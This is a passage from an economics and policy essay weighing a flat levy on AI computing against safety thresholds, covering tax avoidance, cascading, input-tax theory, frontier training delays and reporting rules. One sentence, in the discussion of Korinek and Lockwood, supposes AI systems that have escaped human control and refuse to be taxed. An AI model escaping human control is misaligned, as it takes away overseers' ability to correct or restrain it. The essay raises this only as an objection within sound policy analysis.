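A government could respond by attributing the subsidiary's computing to its parent, as the US rule on remote access does. That would work for a company that keeps its headquarters in the taxing country, but not for one that was foreign to begin with. An American developer would pay the levy on its training, while a foreign rival selling to the same American customers would pay it only on inference. Over time this would favour foreign developers or encourage American ones to move their headquarters.

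To treat domestic and imported AI services alike, the United States would have to charge for the training behind the imports. The European Union does something comparable with its carbon border charge, under which importers pay for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. But a tonne of steel is sold once, while developers can sell the use of a trained model indefinitely. A 3% levy on a foreign training run that cost $500 million would be $15 million. Spread over 10 trillion tokens, that adds $1.50 per million tokens, and over 100 trillion it adds 15 cents. When sales begin, nobody knows how many tokens will be sold, so nobody knows the right charge per token. The government could instead charge the full $15 million when the model enters its market, but if every country did that, the developer would pay many times over for the same run.

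Besides cooperating on collection, countries would therefore need to share information about who rents chips, agree on which country may tax a training run, and give credit for levies paid elsewhere. They might also agree on a minimum rate. Under the global minimum tax on large companies, if one country taxes profits below the minimum rate, another can collect part of the difference. A similar rule for computing would reduce the gain from moving it to a tax haven.

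Such an agreement could start without every country. The United States has 72% of AI computing capacity, and an agreement between it and a handful of other host countries would also cover most of the remaining capacity outside China. But any country that stayed out could gain by attracting data centres, and the higher the tax rate, the more it would gain.

### Existing taxes on cloud services

Some governments already tax cloud computing by where the customer uses it, and Chicago is the best-known example. Its tax on leased property also covers the remote use of someone else's computer. The rate rose from 9% to 11% in January 2025 and to 15% in January 2026.

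Chicago taxes customers who use the service in the city, wherever the servers are. The 15% rate is well above the 6% at which the developer in the example would move to a foreign data centre, but a Chicago customer saves nothing if the servers move to Iowa. A company with offices elsewhere pays only on the share of its use that takes place in Chicago, which gives it some reason to attribute more of that use to the other offices. A company that buys its own servers avoids this tax, although it may owe sales tax on the equipment.

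The Illinois Supreme Court has limited Chicago's power to tax transactions outside its borders. The city tried to tax cars rented in nearby suburbs by assuming that Chicago residents would mostly drive them in the city. In 2017 the court rejected this because the tax was based on where people were expected to use the cars. A city that taxed a training run would face a similar question if the developer's engineers worked in several places and the chips ran in another.

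Several states' sales taxes cover some of the same services. Texas taxes data processing but exempts a fifth of the price. New York taxes software that customers use remotely, and Maryland has charged 3% on many data and technology services since July 2025. These taxes depend on legal categories such as software, leasing and data processing, so a company may owe tax on one kind of cloud service and none on another that does the same job.

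There is little good evidence on how customers have responded to these taxes. Chicago's increases are recent, and cloud spending has grown so fast everywhere that tax revenue could rise whether few or many customers had left or relabelled their purchases.

Online shopping is a rough comparison. American shoppers owed tax on goods from other states, but few declared it, so buying from Amazon was often tax-free in practice. When states began to make Amazon collect the tax, households in those states cut their spending on Amazon by about 9%, according to the economists Brian Baugh, Itzhak Ben-David and Hoonsuk Park. In 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed states to require even sellers with no premises in the state to collect the tax. To collect a levy on imported computing, the US would need the same power over cloud companies in other countries, where an American court order may be hard to enforce.

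## The cost of taxing computing as an input

Even if a government could apply a compute levy to every chip, it would collect much of the money from businesses that buy computing to produce other goods and services. A bank uses it to check payments for fraud, and a drug company uses it to screen molecules. Premise 6 is the assumption that taxing all uses of computing, including these, costs society little.

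### Tax on top of tax

Suppose a cloud company rents chips to an AI company for $100. The AI company adds $60 of its own costs and sells access to its model to a software firm for $160. The software firm adds $140 of work and sells a tutoring program to a family for $300. Now suppose the government taxes each sale at 3% and each firm passes on all its costs, including the tax.

| Sale | Price before this sale's tax | Tax |
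|---|---|---|
| Chips, to the AI company | $100.00 | $3.00 |
| Model, to the software firm | $163.00 | $4.89 |
| Tutoring program, to the family | $307.89 | $9.24 |

The total tax is $17.13, or 5.7% of the original $300. The chip time is taxed three times and accounts for $9.27 of the total. Nearly half of the total falls on the firms' other costs, such as staff, which aren't computing.

If an input passes through n sales and each bears tax at rate t, the effective rate on that input is

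(1 + t)^n − 1.

| Number of taxed sales | At 1% | At 3% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 6.1% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 9.3% | 52.1% |
| 5 | 5.1% | 15.9% | 101.1% |

Cascading therefore violates the condition behind premise 1. The legal rate is flat, but a company that rents chips directly pays 3% on them, while a family that buys the same chip time through three firms pays 9.3%. Cascading also makes trade harder to tax correctly. Members of the European Economic Community had replaced their cascading turnover taxes with value-added tax by 1970, according to the Tax Foundation. Under the old taxes, a government could not easily tell how much to refund on an export or charge on an import, because the amount depended on how many firms had handled the product.

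A government can avoid most of this by charging the tax once, when the chip runs. In the example, the tax is then $3 no matter how many sales follow.

### Owning instead of renting

A tax on sales also affects which jobs firms do for themselves. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that a sales tax falls on market transactions but not on the same transactions inside a firm, so it tends to make firms larger, though he doubted that such taxes were the reason firms exist. If the AI company in the example bought its own chips, the first sale would disappear and the total tax would fall to $13.94. If one firm did all three jobs, the tax would fall to $9.

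Under a 3% tax on cloud bills, a developer saves money by owning its chips if that costs less than 3% more than renting them before tax. If a training run costs $500 million on rented chips and $510 million on the developer's own, the developer can spend an extra $10 million to avoid $15 million in tax, saving $5 million. The government loses $15 million in revenue, and the extra $10 million is wasted. De Mooij, Hebous and Keen (2025) write in *Efficiency Aspects of the Value Added Tax*, an IMF paper, that merging to avoid a tax only changes the form of the loss. The tax would also fall on OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent, and largely spare Google's own chips.

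Taxing owned chips on their market rent would remove this incentive, provided that the government left later sales of AI services alone.

The best measurement of Coase's effect comes from Washington State's legal cannabis market. The state first charged 25% on every sale, from grower to processor, processor to shop and shop to customer. In July 2015 it replaced this with a single 37% tax at the shop. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2021), in *Vertical Integration and Production Inefficiency*, found that before the change about 94% of the product came from firms that both grew and processed it. That share then fell by 4.6 percentage points, and production rose by 23%. The difference in integration was more than twice as large among firms that entered later, which had not already paid for facilities to do both jobs. The market was only a year old, so other growth may explain part of the rise in production.

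A 3% levy is much lighter than a 25% tax, and by the long-run estimate of Hansen and colleagues, it would raise the share of integrated production by only about 1%. Large developers might respond more strongly, since many already rent some chips and own others. The same reform also casts doubt on the assumption that firms pass taxes on in full. *Getting into the Weeds of Tax Invariance* (Hansen, Miller and Weber, 2017) found that processors kept two-thirds of what they saved when their tax ended.

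China's experience is a closer parallel to computing because it involves services that businesses buy from each other. When China replaced a turnover tax on services with a value-added tax, the affected firms' sales, employment and research spending rose. *How Distortive are Turnover Taxes* (Xing, Bilicka and Hou, 2022) attributes the gains mainly to manufacturers buying more services from outside firms.

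### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Charging the levy only once stops the cascading, but the levy still falls on an input. Many economists are reluctant to tax inputs, however low the rate, because of a theorem from 1971. In *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*, Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government that can tax whatever consumers buy or sell, at any rates it likes, should keep production efficient, even though its taxes distort what consumers do. Production is efficient when the economy cannot make more of one product without making less of another or using more inputs. To keep it efficient, the government should leave transactions between firms untaxed.

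Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with $60 of computing and $40 of staff time, or with $30 of computing and $70.50 of staff time. It chooses the first method, which costs $100 instead of $100.50. A 3% tax on computing raises the two costs to $101.80 and $101.40, so the insurer switches to the second. If competition keeps prices equal to costs, customers pay $1.40 more. The government collects 90 cents of that, and the other 50 cents is wasted because the second method uses $0.50 more in resources.

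The government could instead have taxed the insurance itself at 1.4%. Customers would have paid the same $101.40, the insurer would have kept the cheaper method, and the government would have collected the whole $1.40.

A uniform tax on computing still distorts firms' choice between computing and staff time, because it taxes only computing. The resulting waste disappears only if firms cannot vary their mix of inputs, or if every input bears the same tax. De Mooij and colleagues therefore describe the preference for "a low rate on a broad base" as often misplaced. A turnover tax has a very broad base, but partly because it counts the same inputs again at every sale.

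The theorem rests on several assumptions, and AI strains at least three of them:

- **Firms earn no untaxed excess profits.** Diamond and Mirrlees assumed competition and constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If a few chip makers or AI companies earn large profits that the government can't tax directly, an input tax may be a roundabout way to reach them.
- **The government can tax every consumer purchase.** Diamond and Mirrlees gave subsistence farming as an exception. Free chatbots are a modern one, because they have no price to tax. De Mooij and colleagues note that some inefficiency in production is generally appropriate when final sales escape.
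- **Production harms nobody else.** If it does, a tax that discourages it can be a gain.

Anyone who proposes a tax on all computing has to show which of these gaps it fills and why a more direct tax would not fill it better, because the gaps alone do not justify the broader tax.

### Taxing AI where people consume it

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, apply the theorem to a future in which AI gradually takes over most work. In their first stage, wages shrink as a source of revenue but people still consume most of what the economy produces. They recommend taxing that consumption, including chatbots, digital services and household robots, and exempting AI that businesses use. In this stage they consider a tax on computing hardware a secondary option, because it discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter summary,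 liken it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory post at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

Their advice changes in a second stage, when AI systems produce most of the economy's output and also use much of it, for example to build ever more data centres. A tax on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital, and taxes on computing would become more useful.

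In their simplest model, an AI system owns all the capital and people live on the tax. The government has to decide each year how much to take and how much to leave to grow, much like the owner of a forest. The best rate is

tax rate = 1 − β,

where β is the value people place on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the government takes 4% a year of what the system has left after its own spending. Under a different assumption about how readily people postpone consumption, and with capital returning 20% a year, the rate rises to about 11%.

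This would be a tax on what an AI system owns rather than on each hour of computing. It assumes that the government can still collect it. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that had escaped human control would allow anyone to tax them. Weinzierl expects that taxing capital would be fairly easy if people remained in charge, because most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits.

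### What a business exemption leaves out

A value-added tax offers one way to exempt business use, because each firm deducts the tax it paid on its purchases. In the tutoring example, the cloud company would send the government $3.00, the AI company $1.80 and the software firm $4.20. The total is $9, or 3% of the family's $300, and it would be the same however many firms were involved.

Some businesses can't claim the deductions. Many countries exempt financial services from value-added tax, so a bank charges no tax on those services but cannot recover the tax on what it buys. The bank would bear the full tax on rented computing, which would give it a reason to run its own chips.

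Suppose the government follows Korinek and Lockwood and charges the special tax on AI services only when consumers buy them. Someone who uses a chatbot to prepare a tax return would pay the special tax, but someone who hires an accountant would not, even if the accountant uses the same chatbot. The computing used to produce cars, medicines and banking services would also go untaxed, as would every commercial training run. Exempting business purchases would therefore bring back untaxed alternatives and the disputes over classification that a tax on all computing was meant to end.

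The government could close these gaps by taxing everything that consumers buy, including the accountant's services and the car. But that would be an ordinary consumption tax, which would treat a product made with a lot of computing the same as one made by hand. Albrecht (2026) similarly argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on AI services with a business exemption is just a sales tax and shouldn't be called a compute tax.

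Premises 1 and 6 therefore conflict, because a levy is hardest to avoid when it covers every business use, but exempting them all would minimize waste. In practice, many governments tax some business purchases and exempt others. De Mooij and colleagues cite estimates that about 40% of the revenue from American and Canadian retail sales taxes comes from business purchases.

### The critics

Albrecht mainly relies on Diamond and Mirrlees's argument, and adds that the cost "cascades" through every product that relies on a model. It would cascade if the government taxed each sale, but under a levy charged once, the $3 on the chips adds 1% to the family's $300 bill.

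Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht cites a result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd that governments should not tax capital, because doing so reduces investment and eventually lowers wages. But De Mooij and colleagues say the claim that such taxes do very great damage is less clear-cut than economists once thought, and that many economists now accept some taxation of ordinary returns to capital.

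Albrecht even raises the possibility of subsidizing computing, because a company that buys chips helps manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply, and one that builds a better model may make possible inventions it will never profit from. But Albrecht is wary of arguments from side effects in either direction, because people can claim side effects to support almost any policy.

ITIF is more concerned about growth. The Congressional Budget Office projects productivity growth of only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. ITIF argues that a compute tax would slow the technology most likely to raise productivity growth. It also disputes the need for new revenue. By its estimate, labour's share of income, now about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined. It has fallen by about 0.1% a year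 over the past 73 years. That is a fair reply to the claim that the tax base is already collapsing, but a weaker one to Korinek and Lockwood, who are preparing for a future that departs from this trend.

Korinek agrees with the critics about how much money a compute tax would raise. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that Albrecht quotes, that it would raise "a little bit of money".

### Reasons to tax an input anyway

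Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out harms from AI, including social damage and existential risk, and consider only how to raise revenue. A tax on harmful computing could correct for those harms, but the tax on each use would have to match the harm it causes. A flat levy adds the same percentage to the cost of a dangerous training run and a weather forecast, so it must tax the first too little, the second too much, or both.

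A second reason concerns jobs. In the same newspaper article, Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) provides a theory to support this view. A company that develops a machine to replace workers considers its own savings but ignores the effect on wages elsewhere. If the government could compensate the people who lose out cheaply, it should let the company proceed and redistribute the gains. When compensation is costly, the government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that makes them more productive, even if this reduces efficiency somewhat.

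Steering is more beneficial where the safety net works badly. Its benefit grows at first as technology devalues labour, then declines, because by then protecting wages achieves little and direct redistribution works better. Korinek can therefore support steering now and still recommend consumption taxes for an economy in which most work has disappeared.

A flat levy, though, is a poor way to favour some uses of computing over others. An earlier draft by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) gives AI assistants that make workers more productive as an example of technology worth encouraging, but the levy would tax those assistants at the same rate as software that replaces workers. It would make all computing more expensive relative to labour, which may save some jobs. To favour the assistants, the government would need different rates and a way to tell them apart from the software that replaces workers.

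Some people favour taxing machines because the existing system taxes workers more heavily. Albrecht cites Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson's observation that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Albrecht would correct that imbalance before inventing a new tax. The theorem also offers limited support for taxing machines on these grounds, because Diamond and Mirrlees allowed for taxes on wages and still found that inputs should go untaxed, provided that the government had set all its other taxes well.

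A computing tax is easier to enforce without a business exemption, since nobody can claim a false refund or pass off personal use as work. Hansen and colleagues make a similar point about turnover taxes, noting that governments with limited capacity to catch evaders can do better with a turnover tax than with a value-added tax because firms have no deductions to exaggerate.

### What a low rate costs

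How much these advantages have to outweigh depends mainly on the rate. De Mooij and colleagues give a formula for the waste that occurs when a tax leads firms to change their mix of inputs:

waste ≈ ½ × α × (1 − α) × σ × t²,

as a fraction of the firms' total costs. Here α is the share of costs that bears the tax, and σ measures how readily firms replace taxed inputs with untaxed ones. If the tax is 5%, half of all costs bear it and σ is 2, the waste is 0.06% of costs.

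A levy on computing alone raises about α × t, so the waste per dollar of revenue is about

½ × (1 − α) × σ × t.

Suppose computing makes up 10% of costs and σ is again 2. The tax then wastes 0.9 cents per dollar of revenue at a rate of 1%, 2.7 cents at 3% and 9 cents at 10%. In the imaginary country that spends $500 billion a year on computing, a 3% tax would raise nearly $15 billion and waste about $400 million.

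The formula leaves out slower innovation, which is what worries ITIF most. A one-time loss of $15 billion would be about 0.05% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and productivity growth of 1.4% a year would make it up in about two weeks. If the levy slowed research, however, the loss would build up from year to year, and nobody has a good estimate of how large it would become.

Premise 6 is therefore plausible for a tax of a few percent charged once. If the government charged the same 3% at each of three sales, the effective rate on chip time would be 9.3%, and the waste per dollar collected from chip time would rise from 2.7 cents to about 8 cents.

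## Can a flat levy do the work of a safety threshold?

A levy of a few percent, charged once, causes little economic waste and gives developers little reason to avoid it. Premise 7 holds only if the levy's price, revenue or records would also lead developers to take the precautions that a threshold legally requires.

### Saving money and escaping scrutiny

A developer may avoid a rule to save money or to escape scrutiny. It may fear that an evaluation will find a fault, delay a release or expose a secret project, or that a regulator will ban the model. Premises 1 to 5 are only about money. They explain why a developer can't reduce a flat levy by splitting or relabelling its work, but a levy doesn't subject the model to scrutiny.

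If the levy replaced California's threshold, developers would no longer have a reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but only because the state would have given up the safety duties that a run of 1.1 × 10^26 now brings.

If the state keeps the threshold and adds a 3% levy, staying below the threshold becomes slightly more tempting. In the earlier example, a developer that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP lost $2.8 million by stopping at 10^26. The levy makes computing more expensive, so the planned run shrinks to about 1.17 × 10^26, and stopping at the threshold costs only $2.0 million.

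Avoiding scrutiny can also be worth far more to a developer than avoiding any likely tax. A 3% levy on a $500 million training run is $15 million. If an evaluation would delay a model that earns $200 million a month by one month, the developer might pay many times the levy to avoid the evaluation.

### One dangerous run among many harmless uses

The levy could still help if it discouraged dangerous computing. Suppose the imaginary country that spends $500 billion a year on computing puts $500 million of that into one frontier training run, and all its other computing is harmless. The run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion in damage, so its expected harm is $100 million, or 20% of its cost.

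The table compares four taxes, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The tax owed is calculated before anyone cuts back, and the last column excludes the revenue, which the government can spend.

| Tax | Owed on the dangerous run | Owed on everything else | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the run only | $100 million | $0 | $5 million |
| 0.02% on all computing | $0.1 million | $99.9 million | $0.005 million |
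| 3% on all computing | $15 million | $15 billion | −$111 million |
| 20% on all computing | $100 million | $99.9 billion | −$5 billion |

The best flat rate is 0.02%, the average harm per dollar of computing. It achieves a thousandth of the targeted tax's gain, because the dangerous run accounts for a thousandth of the spending. Any higher flat rate discourages the dangerous run slightly more but harmless computing much more.

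Even the targeted tax produces a gain of only $5 million, because it shrinks the run by about a tenth and leaves most of the danger. If tests and security measures costing $12 million halved the chance of a disaster, the gain would be $38 million. A tax reduces the amount of computing, but a duty to test and secure models can make the same amount less dangerous. A tax would encourage testing only if it were lower for developers who tested, and the government would then have to judge the tests.

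### How well does computing predict harm?

A tax doesn't have to match harm exactly to be useful. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a government loses by taxing something that only roughly predicts harm. They fit a straight line that predicts each product's harm from a quantity the government can observe. The line's R² is the share of the variation in harm that it explains. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's gain that a tax on the observable quantity can achieve. Both gains are measured relative to a uniform tax, which charges every product the same.

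In a 2018 version of the paper, Jacobsen and colleagues apply this to cars. Two models with the same fuel economy can have very different lifetime emissions if one lasts for many more miles. Fuel economy explains only 29% of the variation in lifetime emissions, so a rule that looks at fuel economy alone achieves about 29% of the possible gain. A rule that relied on noisy laboratory tests of fuel economy achieved more than 95%, so random measurement errors did much less damage than ignoring a car's lifespan.

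If each dollar spent on a particular kind of computing counts as one unit, a flat levy is the uniform tax, so it achieves none of the gain that the R² measures. A levy could do better only if its rate varied with something that predicts danger, such as the size of a training run. The car results suggest that a 30% error in a FLOP count might matter less than ignoring what a model can do or how well its developer guards it.

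Nobody can estimate this R² for AI, because there is no record of catastrophic harm to fit the line to. The relationship may also change quickly, since the first model with a new dangerous ability may add a lot of risk and a tenth model of the same size hardly any. The method also assumes that the harm from each unit stays fixed, so it can't measure the benefit of precautions that make a run safer.

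### How far would 3% slow the frontier?

Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest listed in one undated Epoch AI summary. At the earlier illustrative price of $15 million per 10^25 FLOP, the run would cost $750 million, and a 3% levy would add $22.5 million. Developers have probably trained larger models since then, but the levy would still add 3% to their cost.

Computing gets cheaper so quickly that falling prices would soon offset a 3% levy. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, 27 days of improvement would offset a 3% levy on chip prices. The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, which would offset 3% in about a week.

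The effect on the size of training runs is similarly small. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. If the elasticity ε stays constant, a tax at rate t divides the size of each run by (1 + t)^ε. The delay in years is the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

delay = ε × ln(1 + t) / ln 5.

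The earlier model, in which a developer chooses the size of its training run, implies an elasticity of 1. The table shows the levy rate needed for different delays.

| Delay | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 6.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| One month | 31% | 14% | 7% |
| Six months | 400% | 124% | 50% |
| One year | 2,400% | 400% | 124% |

A 3% levy would therefore delay frontier training by about a week. The delay happens only once, because runs would then keep growing fivefold a year from a slightly lower level. To slow that growth to fourfold a year, the government would have to charge 25% in the first year, 56% in the second and 95% in the third, assuming an elasticity of 1.

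A flat 14% levy would delay the frontier by one month, but it would also fall on everyone else who uses computing. If ordinary users have an elasticity of 0.5, it would collect about $65 billion a year from the country in the example. The developer discussed earlier would also gain by moving to a foreign data centre, as it did at 6%, unless the tax followed the customer.

Developers could also respond by finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue that American limits on chip exports gave Chinese developers such as DeepSeek a strong incentive to do this. They want more such incentives, because efficient AI uses less energy and lets universities and small companies compete. The same incentive is a problem for a safety regulator, since training an equally capable model with less computing doesn't make it safer.

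### Revenue and restraint

Gordon and Patel point out that raising money and slowing AI are conflicting goals. Suppose developers respond strongly to the tax, with an elasticity of 2. A tax on the $750 million run would raise about $21 million at a rate of 3% and $188 million at 100%. At 400%, the run would shrink to 1/25 of its original size and the tax would raise only $120 million. A government that depended on the money would have a reason to stop at 100%, even if its safety advisers wanted a smaller run.

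The conflict is mild at low rates. A 0.1% levy on the country's computing would raise about $500 million a year, enough for a substantial inspectorate, and would hardly affect anyone's plans. The money could pay for enforcing the duties that a threshold imposes, but those duties, and the inspectors' legal power to examine models and order changes, would have to be established separately.

### Prices or limits?

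A government that wants less frontier training could also limit the size of runs directly. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares taxes with limits. With perfect information they give the same result, because for every limit there is a price that leads people to choose the same quantity. When officials don't know what restraint would cost the people they regulate, a tax still sets the price, but they can't predict how much people will cut back. A limit fixes the quantity at an uncertain cost.

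For small errors, the advantage of a price over a limit is approximately

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of officials' error about the cost of one more unit of restraint (the marginal cost). C″ is how quickly that marginal cost rises as restraint increases. B″ is how quickly the marginal benefit changes, and it is usually negative because each further unit of restraint helps less. If the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises, Δ is negative and a limit works better.

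Suppose the danger rises steeply once a run passes 10^27 FLOP, and officials set a tax that they expect to keep runs at 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer values its model 50% more than officials thought, it will train with 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP and pay the tax. A limit would have kept the run below 10^27 FLOP. Weitzman gives the similar example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might bring too few, which would be disastrous, so it is better to order the planes. A tax suits electricity use better, because each additional kilowatt-hour does about as much harm as the one before.

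Other parts of Weitzman's analysis also favour limits for frontier training:

- **Danger and profit may rise together.** A discovery that makes very large runs more valuable may also make them more dangerous. Under a tax, developers would expand their runs at exactly the wrong time.
- **There are few frontier developers, and their costs are similar.** A tax has an advantage when many independent producers can share the work of cutting back, because those with the lowest costs cut the most. That advantage disappears if all their costs move together, as they may when developers buy the same chips. It also requires one producer's restraint to make up for another's excess. Cancelling ten small runs doesn't make one enormous run safe.
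- **A pass-fail test can be cheaper than exact measurement.** Weitzman notes that this can put prices at a disadvantage from the start. Officials can often tell that a run is far above a threshold without knowing its exact size, but a tax bill needs a figure.

The European, Californian and New York thresholds, however, let a developer train a model of any size if it accepts the duties. Weitzman's argument therefore supports a cap on very large runs more directly than it supports these laws. The case for the laws depends on whether the tests, reports and security measures work.

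Tradable permits combine the two approaches. In a cap-and-trade system, the government issues a fixed number of allowances, which companies can buy and sell. Bornstein and Bedi propose such a system to reduce the computing used to deploy AI. Cap-and-trade would be a poor way to control the largest training run, however. If ten developers each received allowances for 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one could buy all the others' and train with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The most dangerous run would then be ten times larger, even though total computing stayed within the cap.

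### Higher rates for larger runs

A government could try to combine a levy with a threshold by charging large training runs more. In an early proposal for a data tax, meant to slow progress towards very general AI, the tax owed was the number of parameters in a model, times the bytes of training data, times a fixed rate. The rate was set so that a chatbot with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion. At that rate, a small model for detecting skin cancer would owe 73 cents.

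The proposal is close to a flat tax per training FLOP, because the compute for a training run is roughly proportional to parameters times data. It is therefore less precisely targeted than it looks. The tax on the skin cancer model is low because the model is tiny. The chatbot's tax was about 200 times the cost of training it. At the same rate, the tax on a hospital model that needed a thousandth as much computing would be $1 million on roughly $5,000 of computing.

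To spare such models, the proposal subtracted a fixed amount from each model's bill and charged nothing if the result was negative. A developer that trained an existing model further would owe the difference between the finished model's bill and the starting model's, so training in stages would save nothing. But every separate model would get its own exemption, so officials would again have to decide what counts as one model.

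A schedule that rises more steeply would target the largest models better, but it would be more sensitive to mistakes about where the danger begins. Suppose a developer gets the same abilities from half as many parameters, with the same data. A proportional tax would fall by half, while a tax that rises with the square of the number of parameters would fall by three quarters.

A simpler schedule would charge 3% on the first 10^26 FLOP of a training run and 50% on the rest. The $750 million run would owe about $305 million, and its developer would do better to shrink it from 5 × 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This schedule would discourage large runs, and because the total tax does not jump at 10^26 FLOP, developers would have less reason to stop exactly there than under a threshold.

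A rising rate would, however, bring back the disputes about definitions. A developer that could pass off $100 million of the run as inference would save $47 million, but under a flat levy it would save nothing. As the earlier proof implies, a rising rate also gives developers a reason to split runs, but frontier developers would more often argue about which computing belonged to a model.

The threshold could also rise with the largest run so far. For example, a government might charge the higher rate only on runs at least 30% as large. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a run as large as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about nine months. This would suit a tax aimed at the first models to reach a new level, but developers could avoid the higher rate by waiting. Officials would also have to know the size of the largest run.

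### What tax records can reveal

The best safety argument for a broad levy is that it would show who uses how much computing. Tax returns would cover even the computing used for runs just below today's thresholds, which developers don't have to report.

The accuracy of those records would depend on who files them. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Evasion was close to zero on income that someone else also reported to the government, but substantial on income that only the filer reported. The audits and letters changed only how much self-reported income people declared.

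For computing, the cloud company would be the other party. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented nearly all their computing, so cloud companies could report most of it. Google's use of its own chips would be closer to self-reported income. Inspectors could check Google's reports against chip makers' sales records and electricity bills, but neither would show exactly how much computing the chips did.

Tax records can also help when nobody sends them to the government automatically. Under a value-added tax, a company wants receipts from its suppliers so that it can deduct the tax it paid, and each receipt is evidence of a supplier's sale. Shoppers don't have this reason to ask for receipts, so the paper trail ends at the final sale.

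Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether firms hide fewer sales when their customers keep receipts. The study covered more than 445,000 Chilean firms, and the tax authority sent about 102,000 of them a letter implying that they were more likely to be audited. Over the next four months, the median firm's declared tax was 7.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. Among firms that sold to both consumers and other businesses, the share declaring more consumer sales than a year earlier rose by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other businesses, the rise was 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Before the letter, firms had apparently hidden fewer of their sales to businesses, which keep receipts, than of their sales to consumers.

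In a second experiment, the authority warned half of a group of 5,600 small firms suspected of evasion that it would audit them. The warned firms' suppliers began declaring more tax, but their customers did not. This fits the theory, because an audit of a firm's purchases exposes its suppliers' sales. The authority audited only about 27% of the firms, partly because of an earthquake, but the warned firms it audited were broadly similar to the unwarned ones it audited.

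A compute levy without deductions would lack this feature of value-added tax, so a developer and a cloud company could both gain by hiding a sale. Income tax would partly offset that incentive, because a profitable company wants to deduct what it spends on computing. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, declaring $100 of computing saves $21 in income tax and costs $3 under a 3% levy. The incentive to declare is weaker for a developer that makes losses and can't use the deduction yet.

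### Broad reports and narrow duties

A government could get these records even with a tax rate of zero, by requiring cloud companies and data-centre operators to report how much computing each customer used. Regulators could then question the largest users and impose duties on those training the most capable models.

This design still has thresholds, but the one for reporting could be very low. Suppose cloud companies didn't have to name customers who spent less than $100,000 a year. To hide a $500 million training run, a developer would have to split the spending among more than 5,000 customers. Planning a run slightly below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would be far easier. The reports would also show regulators that somebody had bought enough computing for such a run.

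Regulators could also start with the 20 largest users of computing rather than everyone above a fixed amount. A developer would find it hard to stay just below the cutoff, because its rank would depend on how much its rivals used. The list would include companies that mostly answer requests or run ordinary software, so regulators would have to find out what each had used its computing for and drop those that had trained nothing of concern. They couldn't learn this from the levy's records, because part of the appeal of a flat rate is that nobody has to declare a purpose.

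Governments could get much of the same information through narrower rules. They could require cloud companies to check large customers' identities, or require owners of large chip clusters to register them.

| Method | Who reports | What regulators learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reporting, with or without a levy | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | How much computing each customer uses | The purpose, and computing abroad or on hidden chips |
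| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Who is behind large orders | Companies that use their own chips |
| Cluster registration | Owners of large clusters | Where the chips are and how much they could do | Who uses them, and smaller clusters |

Customer checks cover rented chips, and cluster registration covers chips that developers own. Together they would give a safety regulator most of the information it needs about the largest runs, without requiring reports on every bank and hospital. Broad reporting would also let the regulator add up purchases from many cloud companies, but a single office could do this if cloud companies sent it the results of their customer checks.

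Registration has its own problems with thresholds and units. President Biden's revoked order also called for reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. That is about 101,000 H100s if their speed is measured with 16-bit numbers, or about 51,000 if it is measured with 8-bit numbers. The 76,000 chips in the earlier $500 million run would have fallen below the threshold by the first measure but exceeded it by the second. A lower threshold would make this ambiguity less important.

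A tax mainly adds an existing administrative system to these methods. Faivre and Cen note that companies already know how to file tax returns, and that governments already have the staff and procedures to audit them. A tax office could therefore start sooner than a new AI regulator. But American law generally prevents the tax office from sharing returns with other agencies, so Congress would have to allow an AI regulator to see them.

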